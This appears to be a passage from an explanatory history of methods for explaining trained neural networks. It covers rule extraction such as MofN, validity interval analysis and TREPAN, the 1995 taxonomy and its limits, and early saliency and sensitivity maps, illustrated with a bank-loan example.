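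SUBSET produced 322 promoter rules with 1,582 conditions. MofN's rule sets were far smaller, although its individual rules were slightly longer, and C4.5 and the other programs that worked without a network produced slightly smaller sets still. MofN reduced one network of about 3,000 connections to nine rules, but five of the nine were still weighted sums. One of the five holds if 4.0 times one count of matching letters, plus 1.5 times a second count, minus 1.5 times a third, is more than 10. Towell and Shavlik admitted that the rules were somewhat murky. They judged readability by counting rules and conditions and by looking through examples themselves. They counted before the simplification step, which can turn one rule into several. The rules also showed that the network had learned to ignore a set of conditions about how the DNA twists, which suggests that these matter less than the literature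 had claimed.

Towell and Shavlik also tested MofN on an artificial problem where they knew the correct rules. It used 432 invented figures described by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. For one concept, a figure belongs if exactly two of its six features have a particular value. Expressing this takes 15 ordinary rules of six conditions each, or a single rule of the form "at least two, but not three". Towell and Shavlik damaged the correct rules, for instance by deleting or swapping conditions. They then built a network from the damaged rules, trained it and extracted rules from it. On a simpler concept, MofN recovered the original rules after four of five kinds of damage and added some useless conditions after the fifth. On the "exactly two" concept, seven of 15 kinds of damage left the network unable to learn even its training examples. Whenever the network did learn the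 concept, MofN extracted the correct rules. So MofN can recover a rule that a network has learned, at least when the rule has this form.

DNA may also suit M-of-N rules unusually well, because a protein can bind to a promoter at several points and may bind even if only most of those bonds form. Towell and Shavlik raised this possibility and called for tests on other kinds of problems.

In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer objected that weighted sums gave too much detail for people to reason about. Their program looks for M-of-N rules without weighted sums, including nested ones, where one M-of-N rule is a condition of another. It can't try every rule, because a unit with 20 inputs has more than 46 billion possible rules if conditions can be negated, even without nesting. It compares the unit's weights with a small number of ideal patterns,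 or templates, and picks the closest. The template for a simple rule with N conditions puts equal weight on the N inputs with the largest weights and zero on the others. If the inputs are coded as −1 and +1, a unit with 20 inputs needs at most 110 templates for simple rules, or 1,250 with nested rules included.

On the promoters, this gave a single rule, which holds if a sequence matches at least five of 13 letters at fixed positions. It classified 87.6 per cent of new sequences correctly, compared with 94.2 per cent for the network. On records of votes in the US Congress, the extracted rules predicted a member's party as well as the network did (95.9 and 95.7 per cent). The rule the program found most often there was nested, and holds if at least five of six conditions are true or if a seventh is. How much accuracy was lost by using a simple rule varied from problem to problem, as Holte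 had found when he compared one-feature rules with trees.

### Proving rules about a whole network

These methods all describe a network unit by unit, so they work best if each hidden unit stands for something and is either on or off. Towell and Shavlik arranged this by building the network from rules. Training could still change what a unit meant, making its original name misleading.

Thrun pointed out that most networks do not meet these requirements. A distributed representation spreads information over many hidden units, none of which has a clear meaning alone, and their activations can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This can make rules about single units wrong. Suppose that A and B in the bank's example were hidden units with activations of 0.7. Together they would contribute 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so the unit they feed would be off, although a reader who counted both as "on" would expect the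 rule to apply. Such errors can build up in a network with many layers.

Thrun's method, validity interval analysis, looks for rules about the whole network and tries to prove them. A validity interval is a range within which a unit's activation must lie. To test a rule, the program assumes that an exception exists and checks whether this leads to a contradiction.

Take a very small network for the bank. Its two inputs, debt and time in the job, both run from 0 to 1. The two hidden units apply the usual curve to these sums:

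- unit U: 6 × debt − 2 × time − 1
- unit V: 2 × debt − 4 × time + 1

The output unit refuses an applicant when the activations of the hidden units U and V add up to more than two thirds. Both hidden units respond to both inputs, so a clerk would have trouble giving either one a meaningful name.

To test the rule "if debt is at least 0.8 and time in the job is at most 0.2, refuse", the program assumes that an applicant within these limits gets a loan and checks whether this leads to a contradiction. It first works forwards from the inputs. The sum for U is lowest when debt is 0.8 and time is 0.2, which gives 4.8 − 0.4 − 1 = 3.4, and the curve turns this into an activation of about 0.97. The same applicant gives V its lowest sum, 1.8, and an activation of about 0.86. The program then works backwards from the output. If the applicant gets a loan, U and V add up to at most 0.67. Since V is at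 least 0.86, U would have to be below zero, which is impossible. The rule therefore holds for every applicant within the limits, including combinations that nobody has tried.

In a larger network, where inspection isn't enough, the program finds these limits with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum whose variables must satisfy linear constraints. The curve in each unit is not linear, but it always rises, so the program can convert a range of activations into a range of sums. It goes through the layers forwards and backwards, narrowing the intervals where it can. The process settles because the intervals never widen.

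After proving a rule, the program can widen its limits slightly and try again. In the small example, refusal is still certain for debt of at least 0.5 and time of at most 0.5, because U and V can't fall below 0.73 and 0.50. If the rule is widened to cover everyone with debt of at least 0.2, the program no longer finds a contradiction. An applicant with debt of 0.2 and the maximum time in the job gives U and V activations of 0.14 and 0.07 and gets a loan, which refutes the rule. The program can also refute a rule by proving the opposite rule for the same applicants. Failing to find a contradiction isn't enough to refute a rule, because the analysis treats each layer of weights separately, and its intervals can be too wide to prove a rule that is true.

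Thrun applied the method to a network that had learned how the angles of a robot arm's five joints determine the position of its tip. Some combinations of angles would drive the arm into the table, and he wanted rules that separated these from the safe ones. The program started from one safe position, with upper and lower limits on all five angles, and removed eight of the ten limits. Under the resulting rule, the arm is safe if the second angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3. The rule covered 17.1 per cent of all possible positions.

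On average, the first ten rules covered 30.2 per cent of the robot arm's positions, the first 1,000 covered 61.6 per cent, and 10,000 covered only 84.4 per cent. Each rule describes a box, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so the program needs more and more small boxes near it. Duch judged the method's rules numerous and too specific. A person could learn about the easy cases from the first few rules, but 10,000 are too many to read. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description".

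### The 1995 taxonomy

By 1995 there were enough methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to review them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. They started from the view that networks might not realise their full potential without some way to explain them. They also wanted a common basis for comparing methods, as Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) recall in *The truth will come to light*. Their best-known distinction separates three kinds of method by how they treat the network's inner parts.

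Decompositional methods extract rules from each unit and then combine them, as SUBSET does. Pedagogical methods treat the network as opaque and look for rules that map its inputs directly to its outputs. RULENEG, for example, takes one case, reverses each of its conditions in turn, and keeps the conditions whose reversal changes the network's output. Craven and Shavlik's query-based algorithm TREPAN is also pedagogical. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. DEDEC, for example, uses the weights to rank the inputs by importance, then gives selected cases to an ordinary rule learner.

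Thrun's method, validity interval analysis, does not fit this scheme well. Zhou lists it as pedagogical because its rules connect inputs to outputs, but its proofs use every weight in the network. A bank that rented a network from a company that kept the weights secret could therefore run RULENEG but not validity interval analysis. By 1998 the scheme also needed an extra category for methods that turn recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activity back into themselves) into diagrams of states and transitions.

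Andrews and his co-authors also compared the methods in other ways, including the types of rule they can express, how much computation they take, and whether they need a specially trained network. The last is a weakness of MofN, which only works on networks built from rules. They proposed four criteria for the quality of the extracted rules: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify new cases the same way. Researchers measure comprehensibility by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

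Measured this way, consistency and comprehensibility are weaker tests than their names suggest. Rules extracted from two training runs of the same network count as consistent if they give the same answers, even if they do so using different conditions. The comprehensibility measure counts conditions regardless of their form, so a weighted sum can score as well as a plain list of the same length.

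Zhou, who still described rule extraction as a hot topic in 2004, argued that nobody should demand both accuracy and fidelity, meaning agreement with the network. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the rules can either copy it and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. He recommended ignoring fidelity when the aim is a good readable model, and ignoring accuracy when the aim is to understand the network. By this standard, the MofN rules that were more accurate than their own networks on the splice junctions succeeded as a replacement for the networks but partly failed to explain them. Towell and Shavlik wanted to use the rules for both purposes, so they had reason to report both accuracy and fidelity.

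### Limits on any extraction method

According to Zhou's summary, Mostefa Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is, in many cases, NP-hard. A fast method for solving every instance of an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for many other problems, such as finding the best timetable, for which none is known. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. If they are right, no program can quickly extract rules from every network in the cases Golea covered.

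The result concerns the worst case, so programs can still work well on particular kinds of networks or settle for an approximation. MofN is fast partly because it averages the weights and removes groups before it writes any rules, so its rules may not match the original network exactly. Golea found that learning rules directly from data is also NP-hard in many cases, so the result is not a reason to skip the network.

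The ten-input unit shows a different limit. Its 252 rules are a long answer, and a faster computer would not shorten it. Only a richer kind of rule would. M-of-N rules work for units that count their inputs, but not for every function a network can learn. Thrun's robot arm had the same problem when its rules were written as boxes.

Even checking a finished rule can be hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) studies the complexity of this problem and notes that people can often evaluate a network only one point at a time. If a bank's network has 30 yes-or-no inputs, a rule with two conditions covers more than 268 million different applicants. Running the network on all of them would show whether the rule always holds, but the number doubles with every added input. Thrun's method can check all of them at once, though it may not reach an answer. Running the network on a random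 sample would give a good estimate of how often the rule holds, but wouldn't prove that it always does.

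## How did researchers learn a readable model by questioning a network?

Anyone who can run a bank's network can make up an applicant, enter the five facts and see whether the network grants the loan. They can repeat this thousands of times with almost no effort. Earlier programs used the network mainly to check rules that a search had proposed. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated extraction as a learning problem instead of a search problem. A learning program is normally limited to the examples people have collected, but one that imitates a network can generate as many examples as it needs and use the network to label them. In their experiments this was more efficient than searching.

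The 1994 program still produced rules. According to Craven, it had to determine whether every input in a region belonged to the same class, which amounts to checking a rule. For a network with hidden units, this requires something like Thrun's interval analysis. TREPAN, which followed in 1995, needs only the network's output for one complete example at a time, so it works on almost any model, including one whose weights are secret.

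Craven also changed from rules to trees. A set of extracted rules may leave some inputs uncovered, and the gaps get harder to find as the rules accumulate. A tree gives an answer for every input, even when it has only one question. The name TREPAN stands for "trees parroting networks", although Craven admitted that he chose it for its metaphorical meaning (to trepan is to drill a hole in the skull).

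### Inventing applicants

TREPAN first runs the old files through the network and replaces the true outcomes with the network's predictions. It then grows a tree roughly as CART and C4.5 do, but with far more data. If the bank has 800 files and every question splits them evenly, only 25 files remain after five questions, and the sixth question that splits those 25 best may do so only by chance. In the 1995 experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. Here it would generate 975 made-up applicants who would reach that point in the tree and get the network's prediction for each.

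TREPAN invents applicants by drawing each value as often as it appears in the training examples. For numbers such as income, it draws from a smoothed version of the recorded values. The simplest method, picking every value at random from its full range, would produce mostly applicants who look nothing like the bank's customers and would waste questions on people who never apply.

Because the program draws each feature separately, it can still produce a 19-year-old who has been in the same job for 20 years. The version in Craven's thesis partly fixes this by recalculating the frequencies as the tree grows. At each point, it calculates them from the training examples that reach that point, and uses the new frequencies if they differ significantly from those higher up. Below the question "under 25?", it would then draw months in the job from the files of people under 25.

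Craven tested these choices on six datasets by removing them one at a time. When the program drew values uniformly, fidelity was considerably lower on three datasets, and it dropped most on records of telephone faults. When the program used only the original training examples, fidelity was clearly lower on three. Recalculating the frequencies made almost no difference, so it either did not bring the invented examples closer to the real data or did so in ways that did not matter for the tree's fidelity.

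### Choosing questions

TREPAN can put an M-of-N rule at any branching point. It starts with the best single yes-or-no question and searches for conditions to add. With each addition, it can raise the number of conditions that must be met by one or leave it unchanged.

Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone who meets at least two of three conditions: debts above 40 per cent of income (A), less than a year in the job (B), and at least one late payment (C). For simplicity, assume each condition is true of half the applicants, independently of the others. The program compares questions by information gain, which is how much a question reduces entropy. Entropy is C4.5's measure of how mixed a group is.

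| Question | Information gain |
|---|---|
| Is A true? | 0.19 |
| Are both A and B true? | 0.31 |
| Are at least two of A, B and C true? | 1.00 |

The program turns the first question into the second by adding B and raising the required number to two. It then adds C and keeps the number at two, which gives the network's exact rule. A tree with one condition per question would need five questions to express the same rule. To avoid fitting chance patterns, the thesis version rejects any addition that does not significantly change how the question divides the examples.

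M-of-N questions make it harder to invent applicants. To reach a point below "at least two of A, B and C", an applicant must meet two of the conditions. The program therefore picks conditions at random, favouring the likelier ones, until enough of them hold. It never uses the same feature in two M-of-N questions on one path, because finding an applicant who satisfied both could then require solving an NP-hard problem.

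### Where to grow and when to stop

C4.5 grows its whole tree before pruning, so it does not matter which branch it extends first. TREPAN's user sets a maximum size in advance, so the order matters a great deal. The program always extends the end point *n* with the highest value of

*f*(*n*) = reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*))

where reach is the share of examples that get to *n*, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The product is the share of all examples that the tree gets wrong at that point, with the network's answers counted as correct.

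| End point | Reach | Fidelity | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 0.030 |
| 2 | 15% | 70% | 0.045 |
| 3 | 2% | 50% | 0.010 |

TREPAN would extend the second of these. The tree is least reliable at the third, but so few applicants reach it that fixing it would hardly help.

A branch also stops growing when the network appears to give every applicant there the same answer. This can never be certain, so the program keeps generating applicants until it finds an exception or has tested enough of them. Craven's formula for the number needed is *z*²(1 − *ε*)/*ε*, where *ε* is the share of exceptions the user will tolerate and *z* depends on the required confidence. For 95 per cent confidence that no more than 5 per cent of applicants are exceptions, *z* is 1.645, and 52 identical answers are enough.

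### Results on four problems

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on diagnosing heart disease (303 patients), recognizing promoters (468 DNA sequences), recognizing regions of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples) and predicting the party of members of Congress (435 members). They made the last problem harder by leaving out the vote on freezing physicians' fees. They compared TREPAN's trees with trees that C4.5 and ID2-of-3 learned directly from the data. ID2-of-3, like TREPAN, uses M-of-N questions. All figures are percentages for examples that none of the programs had seen.

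| Problem | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Promoters | 85.7 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| Protein coding | 92.4 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Voting | 95.9 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 89.2 | 87.8 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the other trees on all four problems, and the differences were statistically significant except on the promoters. The largest gain was on heart disease, where the tree was almost 11 points more accurate than C4.5's and less than three points behind the network. Such gains shouldn't be expected everywhere, because TREPAN has no lost accuracy to recover where C4.5 already matches the network. Craven wrote in his thesis, which uses the same four problems and two others, that he selected them because networks did better on them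 than trees did.

The next table gives the average number of questions in each tree, followed by the number of conditions in those questions.

| Problem | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 / 17.5 | 15.7 / 48.8 | 11.8 / 20.8 |
| Promoters | 11.2 / 11.2 | 12.6 / 47.5 | 9.2 / 23.8 |
| Protein coding | 155.0 / 155.0 | 66.0 / 455.3 | 10.0 / 36.0 |
| Voting | 20.1 / 20.1 | 19.2 / 77.3 | 11.2 / 20.8 |

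TREPAN's trees always had the fewest questions, partly because Craven and Shavlik limited them to 15. On protein coding they were still more accurate than C4.5's, with less than a quarter as many conditions, but on the promoters they needed about twice as many. The gap on the promoters was much wider in Craven's thesis, where he allowed 31 questions and other settings also differed. TREPAN's trees averaged 105.5 conditions there, compared with 7.0 for C4.5. Craven nevertheless judged TREPAN's trees to be generally about as comprehensible as ordinary ones. He inferred this from their size and did not test whether people could use them.

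The accuracy and fidelity figures together also show how many of the network's mistakes the trees copied. With only two classes, a tree that disagrees with a mistaken network must be right. The network misclassified 15.5 of every 100 heart patients. The figures imply that TREPAN's trees repeated about 14 of those mistakes, corrected the others and added about four new ones. On the promoters, the network made 9.4 mistakes per 100 sequences, and the trees repeated fewer than four of them. A doctor could use the heart tree to look for faults in the network, but a biologist using the promoter tree this way would miss more than half of that network's mistakes.

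On one of the thesis's additional problems, predicting the stress pattern in common English words, TREPAN scored 83.9 per cent and an improved version of ID2-of-3 scored 85.3. Craven attributed TREPAN's lower score largely to the limit on tree size, because its fidelity was still rising when the tree reached 31 questions. The ID2-of-3 trees had 137 questions on average, so a fairer comparison might have favoured TREPAN, but few people would want to read a tree that large.

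### Exchange rates and lifts

Two further experiments in Craven's thesis used networks that other researchers had trained without any plan to extract rules from them. The first network predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. On 216 days held back for testing, its predictions of whether the rate would rise or fall were correct 61.6 per cent of the time. TREPAN's tree scored 60.6 per cent with only five questions. C4.5's tree had 103 questions and scored 52.8 per cent, no better than assuming that the rate would move in the same direction as the day before. With so few test days, none of these differences was significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

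The tree's fidelity was only about 80 per cent, and it stayed there however many questions TREPAN added. Craven noticed that trading on the tree's predictions would still have made and lost money in nearly the same pattern as trading on the network's. He explained that the network often predicted a change close to zero, so a tiny difference was enough to turn "up" into "down", and the tree could not reproduce every such switch. Its predictions matched the network's much better for large movements.

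The second network controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding whether a car should stop at a floor or continue. TREPAN described it with a tree of four questions containing 14 conditions. Although TREPAN was given only situations in which all passengers were going down, the tree agreed with the network in 89 to 92 per cent of cases under three different patterns of traffic. In most of the remaining cases, the network rated stopping and continuing about equally.

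Fidelity gives every disagreement the same weight, so it understated how well both trees described what the networks did when it mattered. Conversely, a tree that agreed with the bank's network about every ordinary applicant but differed on a few very large loans would have high fidelity and could still mislead the bank badly.

### Extraction "using" and "for" neural networks

Every step of TREPAN is designed for fidelity, but Craven and Shavlik also presented its accuracy as an achievement. Zhou thought the whole field was confusing these two aims. He had run into the problem when he and two colleagues built an extraction program. One configuration gave rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, another gave the reverse, and he had no principled way to choose between them.

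Zhou gave the two aims separate names. Rule extraction *using* neural networks is meant to produce an accurate model that people can read, while rule extraction *for* neural networks is meant to explain a particular network. He regarded the first as the field's main aim and the second as secondary.

Since a tree can only copy or correct each of the network's mistakes, there is a limit to how well it can score on a set of borrowers. On each one the network gets right, a tree can earn a point for accuracy and another for fidelity. On each one it gets wrong, the tree can earn at most one point. So, in percentages,

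fidelity + accuracy ≤ 100 + the network's accuracy

If the bank's network is right about 90 borrowers in 100, a tree's fidelity and accuracy scores can add up to at most 190. The tree could score 100 for fidelity and 90 for accuracy, the other way round, or 95 for both.

This matters more the closer a tree is to the limit. For the heart patients, the limit was 184.5, and TREPAN's scores added up to 175.9. The entire gap comes from patients whom the network classified correctly and the tree misclassified. Fixing any of those errors would have raised both scores. Zhou's dilemma is real, but Craven and Shavlik could have improved their trees considerably before they faced it.

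### Replacing many models with one

Questioning works equally well on an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models. Each model might be readable by itself, but a person would have to read all of them to follow the combined decision, as with Breiman's random forests. In 1996 Breiman and Nong Shang proposed growing a single tree on new examples labelled by an ensemble of trees. Pedro Domingos did something similar with rule sets in 1997.

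Craven tried this on the telephone faults, where the black box was an ensemble of 20 networks with about 10,800 adjustable numbers in total. The ensemble put faults in the correct one of three classes only 65.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.3 per cent for TREPAN and 60.7 per cent for C4.5. The extracted tree therefore kept a little over half of the ensemble's advantage over C4.5. It agreed with the ensemble on 89.3 per cent of test cases and had fewer than ten questions on average, so it would have been a reasonable substitute for someone who could not or did not want to run 20 networks.

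### Recent versions

Researchers still use TREPAN as a benchmark. Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) compared it with five other methods, including their own tree-based method, CORTEX, on eight public datasets. CORTEX is designed for data in which some classes are much rarer than others. It penalizes mistakes on rare classes more heavily. The penalty for mistaking class *i* for class *j* is (*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ*)/*Nᵢ*, where each *N* is the number of examples in that class.

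If the network grants 900 loans and refuses 100, mistaking a refusal for a grant carries a penalty of 10, and the opposite mistake carries a penalty of about 1.1. When eight grants and two refusals reach the same point in the tree, labelling that point "grant" gives a total penalty of 20, and labelling it "refuse" gives about 9. CORTEX therefore labels it "refuse", even though this disagrees with the network on eight of the ten applicants. This makes the tree less likely to miss refusals but lowers its fidelity to the network.

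On the credit dataset, CORTEX produced about 12 rules with four conditions each and agreed with the network on 87.5 per cent of cases. An ordinary tree, also weighted for rare classes, agreed on every case but needed 38 rules. Across all eight datasets, CORTEX's average number of rules ranged from 10 to 53, and its agreement with the network from 83.6 to 99.9 per cent. TREPAN agreed with the network less often on every dataset, and on one of them it agreed on only 40.9 per cent of cases.

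These fidelity figures are hard to interpret. Kopanja and colleagues fitted the extracted models to the test data and appear to have scored them on the same data. This would explain why the ordinary tree agreed perfectly with the network on all eight datasets, since a large enough tree can memorise its examples. Craven's tests were stricter because TREPAN never saw the examples used to measure fidelity. The comparison does support Craven's reason for preferring trees. Every tree covered all the cases, whereas the rules from REFNE, which extracts rules directly and allows at most three features in each, covered only 1.4 per cent of the cases in one dataset and none in another.

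In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) looked for rules that describe a network's overall behaviour, whereas methods such as LIME explain one prediction at a time. Their program starts with 100 rule sets and improves them over 200 generations by combining parts of the better ones and making random changes. It scores each rule set by how often the rules agree with the network. A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions.

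They used three medical datasets on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained each network on patients whose measurements all lay in the middle of the usual range, then tested it on similar patients and on patients with extreme values. In one breast-cancer test, the second version needed an average of only 1.5 conditions. It correctly classified 94.7 per cent of the typical patients and 92.5 per cent of those with extreme values, compared with 100 and 75.9 per cent for the network. This is consistent with Holte's finding that very simple rules can classify well.

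It is less clear that the network contributed much. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules directly from the patients' true diagnoses. The rules learned from the network were more accurate than these in 15 of 18 comparisons when the method had no preference for short rule sets, but in only eight when it did. A hospital that has its original data and wants short rules could probably learn them without the network.

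The paper presents NeuroRule as a way to make black-box networks explainable, but its results tables report accuracy, not fidelity. In Zhou's terms, the results are evidence about extraction using networks. On the unusual breast-cancer patients, the rules were 16.6 percentage points more accurate than the network, so the two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of those cases. For these patients, the rules might be a good replacement for the network, but they are a poor description of what it does.

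Sometimes the original data is gone and only the network remains. To imitate this, Kodavanti and colleagues drew random values between each feature's lowest and highest recorded values and used the network to label the results. Accuracy on typical patients fell in every test, by 6.5 points in one heart-disease test but by less than one point in one diabetes test. They suspected that the rules reproduced unreliable answers the network gave where it had seen little training data. Craven had seen a similar loss 30 years earlier when he made TREPAN draw values uniformly. He had also set TREPAN to use at least 10,000 examples at every point in the tree, whereas Kodavanti and colleagues generated only as many as the original dataset contained, so some of their loss may have come from having the network label too few examples.

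## What was proposed in 1995 for explaining a network without replacing it?

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Denmark and Minnesota trained networks to work out from a brain scan what a person had been doing. They already knew this, so the predictions were of little use. They wanted to know which parts of the brain the network relied on, because this might show which parts the task involved. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, proposed showing those parts on a map of the brain.

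### More measurements than scans

The scans came from positron emission tomography (PET), which indirectly measures neural activity throughout the brain. Each scan had 128 × 128 × 48 points, or 786,432 in total (the paper prints 768,432). Mørch and colleagues masked out all but 34,863 of them. They used data from two experiments, each with eight people and eight scans per person. In one, people moved their eyes at eight different rates, and the network predicted the rate from the scan. In the other, each person rested during four scans and did a finger exercise during the other four, and the network classified each scan as rest or exercise.

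A network that took in every point directly would need almost 350,000 weights for just ten hidden units. With only 64 scans to learn from, a huge number of different settings would fit the data equally well. Mørch and colleagues therefore described each scan as a mixture of patterns, called principal components, which capture the ways the scans differ from their average. Since 64 scans never need more than 64 patterns, each scan shrinks to at most 64 numbers without losing any information. The network then computes

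*F*(*x*) = Σₐ *W*ₐ tanh(*w*ₐ · *B*ᵀ*x*)

where *x* is the scan minus the average scan, *B*ᵀ*x* is the amount of each pattern in it, *w*ₐ and *W*ₐ are the weights into and out of hidden unit *a*, and tanh is a curve that levels off at −1 and +1.

This made training possible but made the network harder to interpret. Its weights applied to patterns spread over the whole brain, so nobody could look up the weight for a particular location.

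### Deleting one point at a time

Mørch and colleagues defined the saliency of a point as the change in the network's error on the training scans when they removed that point:

saliency of point *i* = *E*(*W*ⁱ, *B*ⁱ) − *E*(*W*, *B*)

Here *E* is the squared error, *W* is the network's weights and *B* is the set of patterns. *B*ⁱ is *B* with point *i* set to zero in every pattern, and *W*ⁱ is the weights after retraining without that point. Because they had already subtracted the average scan, setting a point to zero is the same as giving every scan the average value there.

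Followed exactly, the definition requires training a new network for each of the 34,863 points. Mørch and colleagues found three cheaper versions:

1. Keep the original weights and only recompute the error, which gives *E*(*W*, *B*ⁱ) − *E*(*W*, *B*).
2. Estimate that difference from the slope and curvature of the error with respect to the patterns.
3. Use the slope alone.

On three horizontal slices of the brain, all three versions gave almost identical maps. When the researchers used fewer points from a single slice, the estimates from slope and curvature got worse, so these shortcuts suit problems with very many inputs.

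None of these comparisons included retraining, so they don't test the decision to leave it out. Mørch and colleagues defended that decision by arguing that activity at neighbouring points is highly correlated, so losing one point among thousands should barely change the best weights.

Leaving out retraining also changes what the map measures. If two points always have the same value, a network retrained without one can use the other, so both have a saliency of zero under the full definition, even if the original network relies heavily on them. With the original weights, both can score highly. The version without retraining is therefore arguably a better description of the trained network, while the full definition shows whether a network needs the point at all.

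For the eye movements, the largest cluster of salient points was in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain. For the finger exercise, the map highlighted the primary sensory-motor cortex, which helps control movement. Mørch and colleagues noted that the eye-movement map agreed with two other analyses of the same data. This suggests that the network had found a real effect, but it is weak evidence that the map was faithful to the network. The other analyses found the same region without a neural network, so the agreement could come from the scans alone. Mørch and colleagues also did not report how well either network predicted new scans.

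The error adds up mistakes over all the training scans, so each network has a single map that summarises the whole model. In the terms used for Anna's loan, the map is a global explanation. A doctor could not use it to find out why the network had classified one patient's scan as "resting".

### Slopes, weights and deletions

The word "saliency" came from pruning. In Optimal Brain Damage (1990), LeCun, Denker and Solla estimated how much deleting each weight would raise the training error, then deleted the weights that mattered least. Mørch and colleagues applied the same idea to inputs. They acknowledged that when a network has few inputs and many examples, their measure resembles one that Utans and Moody had used on networks for rating corporate bonds. Other researchers had scored inputs without deleting anything.

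The most common alternative was sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) dates the technique to the 1960s, when researchers studied how small changes to the inputs and weights of learning systems caused misclassifications.

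In *Neural Nets Tell Why*, a 1991 article in a programmers' magazine, Klimasauskas explained a refused loan by changing a network's inputs and observing the effect on its score. The network gave the applicant a score of 0.3, where anything below 0.5 meant refusal. Raising the applicant's income by 10 per cent increased the score to 0.60. Cutting expenses by 10 per cent increased it only to 0.40, and owning a home instead of renting made almost no difference. Klimasauskas concluded that low income was the main reason for the refusal. This is a local, post-hoc explanation, and it includes a counterfactual, since the network would not have refused the applicant if their income had been 10 per cent higher.

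G. David Garson published a method the same year that uses the weights instead. According to R-bloggers' *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013), it follows every connection from an input through the hidden layer to the output, adds up the weights, and expresses the total relative to the other inputs. Because it uses absolute values, it can't show whether an input raises or lowers the output, and it can overrate an input. For example, age might activate one hidden unit that counts towards refusal and another that counts against it. The two effects may largely cancel out, but Garson's method adds them together. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance in artificial neural networks using simulated data* later tested such methods on simulated data, because with real data nobody knows the true importance of each input.

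In 1994 Zurada and colleagues used derivatives, which are the slopes that Klimasauskas had estimated by changing the inputs slightly. A slope and a deletion can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose Anna's bank scores applicants by

score = tanh(3 × debt) + 0.5 × job

where a higher score counts towards refusal. Debt is +1 if the applicant owes a lot and −1 otherwise, while job is +1 for a short time in the job and −1 for a long one. All four combinations are equally common, so the average of each input is zero. The model fits the old files perfectly, and Anna has +1 for both inputs.

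| Measure | Debt | Time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score at Anna's values | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Fall in her score if the average replaces her value | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Rise in mean squared error if the average replaces everyone's value | 0.99 | 0.25 |

Time in the job matters about 17 times as much as debt when judged by slope, but debt matters more when judged by deletion, both for Anna and across all the files. The curve for debt is nearly flat at +1, so slightly lower debts would hardly help Anna, although average debts would help her a great deal. Averaging the slope over all applicants would not fix this, because the curve is just as flat at −1.

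Klimasauskas had noticed the same problem. In his demonstration network, slopes were large only near the borders where the output switched from one answer to the other. He warned that an input can be important even if a small change to it doesn't affect the output, and suggested making the change larger until it does.

Averaging slopes can also hide an input that matters in every case. In *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging* (2012), Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues built on Zurada's work. They scanned six people while a flickering checkerboard appeared on the left of a screen, on the right, on both sides or on neither. In one test, the model had to separate "one side only" from "both or neither". More activity in the region that responds to the left side is evidence for "one side only" if the right side is blank, but evidence against it if the right side is flickering,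 so the positive and negative slopes can cancel out when averaged over all the scans. Squaring the slopes prevents this but loses their direction. Rasmussen and colleagues proposed grouping similar scans and drawing one map for each group, a compromise between one map for all scans and a separate map for every scan.

### One photograph at a time

Image researchers later used the name "saliency map" for something different. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They wanted to see which pixels of a given photograph most affected the score for a class, such as "dog". For a photograph *I*₀ and a class *c* with score *S*, they computed

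*w* = ∂*S*/∂*I*, evaluated at *I*₀

which is the slope of the score with respect to every pixel. The brightness of the map at each pixel is the size of its slope, ignoring the sign. A colour pixel has three slopes, one for each colour channel, and they took the largest. The whole map takes a single backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust weights.

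Simonyan and colleagues' map is a local explanation that ranks pixels by the slope of a class score, so it can be drawn for a photograph whose correct label is unknown. The 1995 map by Mørch and colleagues was global and ranked points by how deleting them affected the network's error, which required the correct answer for every scan.

Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to find objects. Starting from the brightest and darkest parts of each map, a standard program separated the object from its background and drew a box around it. With five guesses allowed for each photograph, the method failed on 46.4 per cent of them in a 2013 competition. The winner failed on 29.9 per cent, but it had learned from examples with the objects' positions marked, while their method had used only the class labels. The maps clearly contained information about where objects were. But finding objects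 is a poor test of faithfulness, because if a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and fail the test.

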